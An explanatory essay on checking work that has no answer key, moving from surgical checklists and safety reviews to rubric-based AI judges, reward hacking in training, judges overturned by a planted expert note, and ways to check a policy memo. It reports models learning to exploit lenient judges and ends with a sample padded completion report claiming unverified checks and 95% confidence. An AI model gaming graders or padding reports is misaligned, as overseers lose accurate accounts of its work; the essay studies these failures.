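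Some later evidence favours the checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, includes a Scottish study of several million hospital admissions that linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths. Deaths did not fall similarly among patients who did not have surgery, so a general trend is a less likely explanation. However, Scotland had introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. The checklist probably helps where teams use it well, but a hospital's reported compliance does not reliably show whether they do.

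A ticked checklist can be poor evidence that the checks were done. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' electronic records. On average, the records had 89% of the checklist items ticked, but the teams had completed only 47%. An item counted as completed only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have dealt with some of the others silently.

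These two averages limit how much evidence a tick could provide. Even if staff ticked every item they completed, only 47 of every 89 ticks would be for completed items. A tick should therefore have raised the probability that the team had completed an item from 47% to at most 53%.

Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) explain in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* how this can happen among conscientious people. They observed 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital, where nurses had to record on an electronic form that the team had completed the checklist. The nurses often ticked every box before the operation began. They agreed that the team never held the final debrief, yet they always ticked the debrief box.

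The nurses had good reasons to do this. The hospital had a target of 100% complete charts, and a blank box could come back as an error three weeks later, sometimes to a nurse who had not been in the room. The form allowed "no" as an answer, but most nurses did not see it as a real option. They also had little power to make a surgeon stop and hold a debrief.

The form had therefore changed the nurses' work but not the surgeons'. It should have revealed that the debriefs weren't happening, but a manager couldn't have learned that from the records.

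### Safety work that leaves people knowing less

Rae and Alexander call this kind of failure "probative blindness". A safety activity is probatively blind if it gives people much more confidence than its ability to reveal real problems justifies. The term applies to a particular use of a method, because the same inspection can be informative in one factory and useless in another.

One example is the battery of the Boeing 787. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, scanned every battery for defects and rejected fewer than 1% of them. In January 2013, batteries failed on two aircraft, and one battery caught fire. Investigators then found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show the defects the scans were meant to find, so a defective battery would have passed about as often as a sound one.

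Further reviews did not help, because each relied on the one before. GS Yuasa had documented a single test, in which a nail was driven into a battery cell, and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. Another supplier, Thales, used that conclusion in its risk analysis. Boeing reviewed the analysis, the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's assessment, and neither found the mistake. The assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours, but both failures happened within the first 52,000 flight hours.

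Rae and Alexander chose four well-known disasters and studied them in hindsight, so their study can't show how common probative blindness is. They offer only cautious hypotheses about its causes. Still, one of the four cases shows that a check can be worse than useless.

In February 2009, the Australian government announced that it would pay for insulation in private homes. That month, industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving reflective foil insulation, and discussed training and worker safety with them. The officials then held risk workshops and brought in outside consultants, but the risk register they finalised in April left out training, competence and workplace safety.

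Four young installers died between October 2009 and February 2010. All four deaths involved a lack of training and supervision, and two of the men were electrocuted while fixing foil with metal staples. After the first death, officials briefed the responsible minister three times in four days on the danger of electrocution, but they recommended keeping the foil, and it stayed in the programme for several more months.

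## Can a rubric or an AI judge replace the missing answer?

When nobody can write an answer key for a piece of work, people often write a rubric and have an AI judge apply it. Developers use the resulting scores to decide whether work is acceptable and to train the models that produce it. The scores are trustworthy to the extent that the judge applies the criteria accurately and the rubric fully describes good work.

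### From criteria to a score

Here is a short rubric for the memo on free buses, with weights made up for the example.

| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the yearly cost and explains how the city would pay it | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Sets out at least two alternatives | 3 | Met | Met |
| Quotes two residents accurately | 2 | Met | Met |
| Makes a claim that its sources contradict | −3 | Avoided | Avoided |
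| Score | | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The judge receives the request, the memo and the rubric. For each criterion it writes a short explanation and answers yes or no. A program then combines the answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

score = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs

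This memo gives the cost but not where the money would come from. Mahmoud and colleagues instruct their judges to give credit only if the answer meets every part of a criterion, so a strict judge awards 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 points out of 12, or 0.67. A lenient judge that accepts the cost as enough to meet the criterion awards full marks.

To accept or reject work, someone picks a threshold, such as 0.8, and sends back anything that scores below it. In training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the judge scores each one. The training software then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely in future and the others less likely, and repeats this for thousands of prompts. A flaw in the rubric affects the score of a single memo only if the memo happens to contain something the rubric misjudges. During training, any answer that benefits from the flaw scores above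 average, so the model tends to learn to exploit it.

### Recognising a better story

The argument for rubrics starts from the observation that people can often recognise good work they could not have produced. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also holds for a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The model wrote several stories from one prompt, compared every pair and picked a winner. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, preferred these picks to unselected stories more than half the time, and did so more often when Qwen3-4B had more stories to choose from.

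The researchers then used such comparisons for training. A frozen copy of the original model compared new stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 training steps, they added a criterion. The newest criterion counted for half the reward, and the older ones shared the other half. They chose this interval after training for 200 steps on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then fell.

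To judge the final result, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the same model before training, in random order. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons. If each had chosen the trained model's story 70.5% of the time independently of the others, they would have agreed on only about 38%, so they were probably responding to the same differences. This is good evidence for the method because the judgments came from people who were not bound by the AI judge's scores.

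But the trained model was compared with a weak one. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, it won 40.0% of the time against an untrained model from the same family with twice as many parameters, and 27.9% against one with 14 billion. The human result shows that training improved the stories, but they may still not be very good.

On HealthBench, a set of health questions with physician-written criteria, the method raised the model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training on a fixed rubric. On a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated, the method raised the score by 25.4% and the fixed rubric by 7.5%. These scores depend on an AI judge. The researchers also drew their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, which should make gains on HealthBench easier.

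### Grader error and missing criteria

A model can get an undeserved high score because the judge misapplies a criterion or the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on medical and science questions. During training, either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) scored the answers. A panel of three more capable models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

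To measure grader error, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just started crediting and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of the errors, the judge gave credit for meeting part of a criterion, as the lenient judge did with the cost of free buses. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer left unstated. In the other 29%, it gave credit for a remark that was on the right topic but did not make the required point, such as one about drivers' pay when the criterion asks whether the city has enough drivers. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly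 the same proportions.

A better judge cannot make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. The judges were the same both times, so a difference in their ability cannot explain the reversal.

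The panel also rated both models' answers on a seven-point scale.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain why. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also got longer and made more false claims.

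This explanation rests on correlations, since the researchers did not retrain the model with a rebalanced rubric. They also trained only once in each configuration. The panel's grades on individual criteria matched human experts' about as well as experts match each other, but its overall preferences may still differ from theirs. However, *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, and this likely bias would have favoured the trained model.

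### AI judges and expert writing

AI judges can favor AI writing even without a rubric. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the abstract or conclusion, from high-quality academic papers and had AI models write a replacement of similar length. AI judges then compared the replacement with the published section, in both orders. With Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as writers and judges, the judges preferred the AI version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time without a rubric. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to generate, the AI version scored higher every time.

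These rubrics had the same weakness as the medical ones. They were long lists of the claims, methods and results that a section should mention, so they rewarded sections that retold the whole paper. A human author often leaves such details out because they appear elsewhere. In the bus memo, a rubric like this would give more credit for adding a fourth option than for explaining the best one clearly.

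Li and colleagues tried to fix this by learning from the published sections. One model wrote rubrics, and another repeatedly revised the instructions for writing them so that the human sections would score higher than the AI ones. On papers not used for the revisions, the average human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the average AI score fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics gave more credit for concision, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

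This is promising, but the experiment used only 13 papers and assumed that the published section was better. The researchers told the revising model to look for real differences in quality rather than superficial signs of AI writing, but a rubric could still widen the gap partly by detecting who wrote the section.

### Does it help to drop criteria at random?

Changing the list of criteria during training might make it harder for a model to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random share of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same criteria at each step, which kept the scores comparable.

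The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to separate test questions every 20 training steps. With the full rubric, both judges' scores rose at first. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. If the training judge had only been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

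The next table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model they trained. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout therefore slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, the late score with dropout was still ten points below the best score without it, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have helped more. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much.

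Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper way to decide when to stop training. They show the model the rubric while it writes answers, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

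Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria cover nearly the same thing and the software drops each independently with a 50% chance, it drops both only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together. Dropping 60% of criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

Evidence from creative writing is mixed. When Motwani and colleagues added dropout to training on a fixed rubric, the model's win rate over its untrained version, as judged by AI models, rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark and fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

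### Judges that can inspect the evidence

An AI judge that can open files, query databases and run code should be harder to fool than one that only reads an answer. Brown and colleagues tested whether such a judge would stick to its findings when someone contradicted them. They used four AI judges and five sets of recorded agent work, from tasks such as fixing software, managing files and searching the web. Automatic tests or similar checks had already established whether each task succeeded.

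Each judge first assessed a job three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this but told the judge, in one added sentence and without evidence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. When the judge's first verdict was correct, switching to the one attributed to the expert was a mistake.

The false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of work, and it affected every judge on all five sets. In one case, an agent moved 200 rows of data to a new database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the expert and failed the work with a score of 0.70.

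In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then overrode it to match the note. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too early. (Three AI models classified the reversals by majority vote, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the four judges.) The Claude judges also reversed themselves somewhat more often when they investigated for longer. That correlation is weak, and it may arise because harder cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

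The note had the most effect when it was a confident statement attributed to an expert, but even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten. On four of the five sets, it was easier to get judges to fail good work than to pass bad work.

A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut harmful reversals by one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 18% to 5%. But the warning also made the judge less likely to correct its own mistakes. When its first verdict was wrong and the note was true, it corrected itself 12% of the time with the warning, compared with 30% without it. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note to expect, so it may work less well elsewhere.

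An agent's completion claim resembles one of these notes, since the agent is telling the judge what verdict to reach. Brown and colleagues did not test completion claims, and a judge may trust an agent less than it trusts an expert. Still, it seems wise to have the judge record its own verdict before it reads the agent's claim.

### When ten attempts agree

Another way to check work without an answer key is to run the same task several times and trust the answer the attempts agree on. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of a set of banking, law and consulting tasks. When all ten attempts gave the same value, that value was incorrect under an expert-written rubric 34% of the time.

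This would be astonishing if the attempts made their mistakes independently. Let e be the chance that one attempt gets a value wrong. With ten independent attempts, the share of unanimous values that are wrong is at most:

e¹⁰ ÷ (e¹⁰ + (1 − e)¹⁰)

If e is 30%, this is about one in 4,800. The expected share is even lower, because ten wrong attempts would also have to give the same wrong value. The observed share was about one in three.

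Copies of one model are far from independent because they have the same training, read the same files and tend to misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Adding more copies does not correct a mistake they all make.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how voting can fail. A task asks for a company's revenue in its final financial report. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft, and a third takes 120 million from the final version. All three give the figure in dollars, although the report is in euros. A majority vote gives 100 million dollars, so both the number and the currency are wrong.

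Disagreement can be more useful. When the Opus attempts disagreed, at least one candidate was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. Someone who checks the candidates against the source files can therefore do better than a vote.

VeriHarness is built to do this with the same model that did the work. One copy investigates disagreements between the attempts by returning to the source files. Another tries to refute the values they all share and looks for requirements they all missed. A fresh copy then reviews both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and plans any corrections. None of the copies is given the answer key or the grading rubric.

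Across five benchmarks, choosing an attempt this way raised average scores over a single attempt by 4.4 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1 with Opus 4.8. Making the corrections raised the gains to 6.2 and 6.4 points. A simpler verifier with the same files and tools, but without the division of labour or written advice on common mistakes, achieved about half the gain from selection. A model can therefore catch some of its own errors if it has evidence to consult and instructions on where to look. The user has to pay for ten attempts before the checking begins.

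### Tests compared with review of the whole work

Programming lets us compare narrow checks with a broader judgement of the same work. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now several generations old, passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none ready to merge as submitted.

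The reviewers used their own short rubric, covering core functionality, test coverage, documentation, formatting and other problems with the code. Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the original developers' average time per task.

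Four submissions are too few to establish a rate, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR (2026) addressed both problems in the larger study described earlier, where maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, the share of fixes they accepted was 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. The gap appeared to widen with newer models, but this trend largely disappeared when METR counted only models that had been the best available at release.

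The tests' failures were more reliable than their passes. Maintainers also reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem. Failures are not this reliable in every test suite, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found false failures.

### Which uses can a score support?

Data from *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) allow a rough estimate of how reliable an AI judge's approval is. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed the same 90 AI-written fixes to Django, a framework for building websites, at low, medium and high effort. They could run code and write their own tests. All the fixes had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stronger tests and a further check of the labels identified 55 as wrong.

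More effort helped. The largest model, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong fixes at low effort and 45% at high effort, which was the lowest rate for any model at any setting. Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted 59% of wrong fixes and 91% of sound ones. An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a fix is sound by only about 1.6, raising the probability from 50% to 61%. A rejection multiplies the odds that a fix is defective by about 4.8, raising that probability from 50% to 83%.

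Even so, an AI judge's rejection is not enough reason to discard work. About one in six Django fixes that pass the ordinary tests fails the stronger tests. At that error rate, a fix the judge rejects still has about an even chance of being correct. A rejection is a good reason to check the fix again, and it often shows where to look, since most rejections of wrong fixes named the defect that the stronger tests had found.

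These error rates may overstate how often the reviewers were wrong, because for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original request may not have required what the stronger test checked. Shen and Zhang work for a company that makes an AI review system, although their results give little reason to rely on one.

For judgement work, a failed criterion can similarly point to an omission. If the judge marks the bus memo down for not explaining how the city would pay, the director can confirm this in a minute. The list of failed criteria is more useful than the total score, which does not show what is missing.

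A score can also help rank drafts, especially when one model wrote them all to the same length and wasn't trained on the rubric. Comparing drafts in pairs may work better than scoring each one separately when quality is a matter of taste. When Motwani and colleagues replaced paired comparisons with separate scores in their training method, its win rate on a fiction benchmark fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more factual, the gain fell only from 14.6% to 13.4%.

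The more drafts a judge ranks, the more likely it is that the top one ranked first because the judge made a mistake. A ranking also cannot show whether any of the drafts is good enough to use.

A high score therefore cannot prove that a memo is good. If the writer of the bus memo adds one sentence about how the city would pay, the strict judge's score rises from 0.67 to 1.00, even though the memo still omits the city's driver shortage.

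## What should be asked of judgement and drafting instead of proof?

The transport director cannot get proof that the bus memo's recommendation is right, but seven requests can make a bad recommendation easier to spot. Any of them can turn into a formality.

| Request | What it can reveal | What it misses | Main cost | How it becomes empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the facts and mark the rest as unchecked | Wrong figures, altered quotations | Bad advice built on true facts | Time with the sources | The writer checks only what is easy |
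| State the assumptions and decisions | A premise the reader knows is false | Assumptions the writer didn't notice making | Minutes to write, longer to test | Caveats that would fit any memo |
| Present the strongest rejected alternative | A close call written up as an obvious one | Options nobody thought of | Nearly a second analysis | The writer picks an alternative that is easy to beat |
| Get a second reader who has not seen the first verdict | Faults that one reader overlooked | Mistakes both readers share | Another full reading | The second reader knows which answer people expect |
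| Compare the draft blind with another | Which draft informed readers prefer | Whether either is good enough | A second draft and the readers' time | The longer or smoother draft wins |
| Ask the person the work is for | A misunderstood request, the wrong tone | Faults that person can't see | Their time and patience | "Any comments?" |
| Score past advice | Overconfidence, repeated mistakes | Whether this memo is good | Months of waiting | Forecasts too vague to be wrong |

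### Check the facts and mark the rest

The best evidence for the first request comes from debt-collection cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant does not respond, the court can grant a default judgment, but its staff must first confirm that the filings meet a list of legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found defects in 4% that should have prevented it.

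They then built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each requirement, along with the passage it relies on. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were right about 5.3 percentage points more often and spent about a quarter less time on each requirement. The assistant helped most where students would otherwise have had to search many pages. Errors about the balance owed fell by 62%, but errors about whether two documents asked for consistent amounts fell by only 5%. The students caught most, but not all, of the assistant's mistakes.

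An agent should attach the passage behind a figure, because the director may never follow a link. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether they would rely on an AI's fact-checks, and put two evidence documents on the same screen as each claim. About 64% of participants opened both documents every time. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked them.

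Marking the rest as unchecked is honest, but readers may misinterpret it. The 2025 study *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested a clinical AI that withheld its inaccurate predictions and told clinicians that it "defers to you". Withholding them reduced the harm from trusting the AI too readily but increased false negatives, where a clinician misses something. Perhaps some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

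The label also needs to name what is missing. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) watched six food scientists check AI answers and concluded in *VArify* that people cannot verify information that is absent from both the retrieved sources and their own knowledge. "I did not check whether there are enough drivers" would help a director who hadn't heard about the driver shortage, but "Some factors not checked" would not.

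### Ask for assumptions before reasons

Asking an agent to justify its advice can make the advice more persuasive without helping people catch mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but made no detectable difference to how often participants rejected wrong advice (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). Explanations did improve decisions overall, mainly because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

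Warren and colleagues also found that explanations did not change how much people relied on wrong advice, but made them less likely to open all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all of it, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also cites research in which people got better at verifying a data analysis when the AI broke it into assumptions they could edit. This suggests that a memo should state its assumptions in a form the reader can check or change. A reader can do that with "The city can hire 40 drivers by January" but not with "This assumes that conditions remain stable."

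### What a confidence score can mean

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the statements it gives 80% confidence are true. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average. They were underconfident on the easiest tasks and more overconfident on hard ones, where a manager would most like to rely on their confidence.

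*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) measures a model's confidence in open-ended answers by asking the same question repeatedly and calculating the share of answers with the same meaning. This worked better than asking the model how sure it was, although the model can repeat the same mistake.

Calibration can also worsen as an answer gets longer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave its own words. The calibration error, which is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. Some statistical corrections kept the error much lower for most of the answer, but they needed examples with known answers.

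For a recommendation, it is not even clear what to measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that measuring calibration requires a confidence score and a judgement of whether the answer was correct, and that defining these for open-ended writing is an open challenge. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to train models to give better confidence estimates for each factual claim. That could help with the memo's figures, but "95% confident that fares should end" would still have no clear meaning. The director can instead ask for confidence in a prediction, such as a 70% chance that passenger numbers rise by at least a fifth within a year.

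### Ask for the strongest rejected alternative

Requiring a memo to include the best case for the other side makes it harder for the writer to hide how close the decision was.

Doctors treating complex lung cancer often have several reasonable options. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that sets out a main treatment, the alternatives, the conditions for each, and the missing information that could change the plan. In one case, a patient on continuous oxygen may have had a tumour return after surgery. The system ranked cautious radiotherapy first, kept a more intensive treatment as a conditional option, and proposed gentler care if tests ruled out the first choice.

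In an offline test, 250 physicians wrote treatment plans unaided, with reference material, and with the system. An expert panel had written the requirements for each case without seeing the plans. On average, unaided plans scored 53.4 out of 100, plans written with reference material scored 61.1, and plans written with the system scored 66.3. The system helped most with setting out candidate treatments and when to switch between them, where its users scored 20.6 points higher than unaided physicians and 8.6 points higher than those with reference material.

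Plans score higher when they contain the kind of content the system is designed to provide, and the study did not measure patient outcomes. Several of the researchers also work for a medical technology company. The result shows that physicians with this support write down more of the alternatives experts want to see, but not whether they make better decisions.

For the bus memo, the strongest alternative is probably to keep fares and run more buses, since most residents asked for that. A writer who has already chosen free fares may describe this option badly. The director can show that description to someone who prefers more buses and ask whether it makes their case.

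### Keep the second reader independent

Agreement between two assessments can mislead people if the second adds no information. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two assessments of a car by the same AI model, one based only on photographs and the other only on specifications. They chose the cars so that the model's final advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

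When the two agreed, seeing the agreement raised participants' acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Without the display, a participant's acceptance was already weak evidence that the advice was right, multiplying the odds by only about 1.13 (70.8 ÷ 62.5), and the apparent second opinion lowered that multiplier to about 1.07 (80 ÷ 75).

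A second reader who has seen the first verdict has a similar problem. Suppose each reader misses 40% of serious faults. If they miss faults independently, both miss 16%. If the second reader copies the first reader's verdict half the time, both miss 28%.

An AI reader may need a fresh conversation for each verdict, too. When Kim and colleagues had an AI assess several criticisms of the same scientific paper in one conversation, its early verdicts influenced later ones. For one paper, it rated three similar criticisms significant with nearly identical reasoning, though experts consistently rated them only marginally significant.

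*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, describes a practical way to handle disagreement. Reviewers first gave their own verdict. If it differed from the reference verdict, they saw the reasons for the reference verdict and could change their answer, keep it, or mark the case as ambiguous because both readings were defensible. They had to give a one-line reason, and the researchers told them it was acceptable to keep their original verdict.

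Forming a view first does not reliably improve a reader's judgement. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence. Three techniques meant to interrupt automatic acceptance failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people practised checking health claims and saw either the evidence or the AI's answer first. About eight days later, those who had seen the evidence first showed no detectable advantage on new claims. The stronger reason to keep readers apart is that the director can then learn more from their agreement.

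### Compare drafts without labels

Readers who can't mark a memo right or wrong may still know which of two they would rather act on. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare unlabelled answers from four AI systems to real questions from doctors. Two physicians who rated the same pair agreed about 74% to 77% of the time, depending on which quality they were judging. But agreement corrected for chance, where 100% is perfect, fell to 9% when they judged how easy the answers were to verify.

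The physicians took a median of 127 seconds per submission. Longer answers did better on accuracy and completeness, and every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. The longer answers may have been better, but a quick reader can also mistake length for thoroughness. OpenEvidence, the company behind one of the systems, ran the survey, and physicians with OpenEvidence accounts favoured its answers more strongly than physicians without accounts did.

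Hiding the author's name matters because the name can change how people rate the same text. In *Man vs. machine*, Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026) gave 366 readers in 11 countries a research blog post by either a person or GPT-4, and told them, truthfully or not, which had written it. Readers rated the AI posts slightly lower, but telling them that AI had written the post almost cancelled the difference. The effects were small and statistically weak, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

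Removing the name from a draft does not always hide its author. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The director could ask for both drafts at the same length and in the same format.

### Ask the reader, and fit the evidence to them

The AI posts that Keenan and colleagues tested were easier to read, according to a standard formula. But more than 80% of the readers had at least a master's degree, and the researchers suspect that these readers preferred more technical writing. Asking a few readers beforehand might have revealed this.

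Specific questions work better than a general request for feedback. "What would you do tomorrow if you accepted this?" can expose a misunderstanding, and "What did you expect to find here?" might prompt the director to mention drivers. The director's approval proves much less, especially if the memo recommends what they already wanted.

What helps people check also depends on their experience with AI and on the task. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants could change their first choice after seeing an AI's suggestion. Wrong suggestions with a written explanation misled people without AI experience 73.3% of the time, and experienced people 36.9%. In the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), AI explanations gave the best results on verbal logic problems but were no better than the AI's answer alone on visual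 puzzles.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that the form of oversight should fit the task and the user. An agent that has built a web page would show the page, and one that has written a data-processing program would summarise its decisions, such as how it handled missing values. Experienced programmers may want to read the code, while beginners may need an explanation and something they can try. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue for a research programme and do not test whether these changes reduce errors.

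By the same logic, the director might get a page with the main assumption at the top, while the finance officer gets the spreadsheet.

### Score old advice, but not by one result

If an adviser attaches probabilities to predictions, someone can score them later. A common method, the Brier score, is:

score = (stated probability − result)²

A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If two advisers forecast events that each have a 50% chance of happening, one who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, while one who always says 90% scores 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't. The overconfident adviser is ahead half the time after one event, but only about 5% of the time after ten.

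*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about luck, and adds that publishing a forecast can change what happens. If a memo warns of crowded buses and the city hires more drivers, the warning may look wrong because it prevented the crowding. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because outcomes depend partly on things the adviser could not have known or controlled.

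A track record takes weeks or months to build, according to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026). An AI adviser's model may have changed by then, and the old record may not apply to the new one. The paper found that AI scoring of forecasters' written reasons can give some earlier indication of their accuracy.

### Two completion reports for one memo

Suppose two agents deliver the same memo on free buses, each with a different completion report.

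| Line | Padded report | Plain report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task complete. The memo is finished and fully verified. | The memo recommends ending fares in January. This is a judgement, and I cannot prove that it is right. |
| 2 | ☑ All figures verified | I compared all nine figures with the city's accounts or the cited source, and they match. The comparison is attached. |
| 3 | ☑ Two resident quotations included | Both quotations match the consultation record. Both residents want free buses, but most people in the consultation asked for more frequent ones. |
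| 4 | ☑ Six sources cited | I opened all six sources and attached the passage behind each citation. I did not look for evidence against free fares. |
| 5 | ☑ All sections present, two pages | I did not check whether there are enough drivers or whether rush-hour buses have room. The memo discusses neither. |
| 6 | ☑ Evidence-based recommendation | I opened with a small town where passenger numbers rose by half, and assumed that this city would respond similarly. |
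| 7 | ☑ Alternatives considered | The strongest alternative is to keep fares and run more buses. I rejected it because I put cheaper travel ahead of shorter waits. |
| 8 | ☑ Quality review passed. Confidence: 95%. Ready to send. | Look first at rush-hour capacity. If the buses are already full, I would not end fares in January. |

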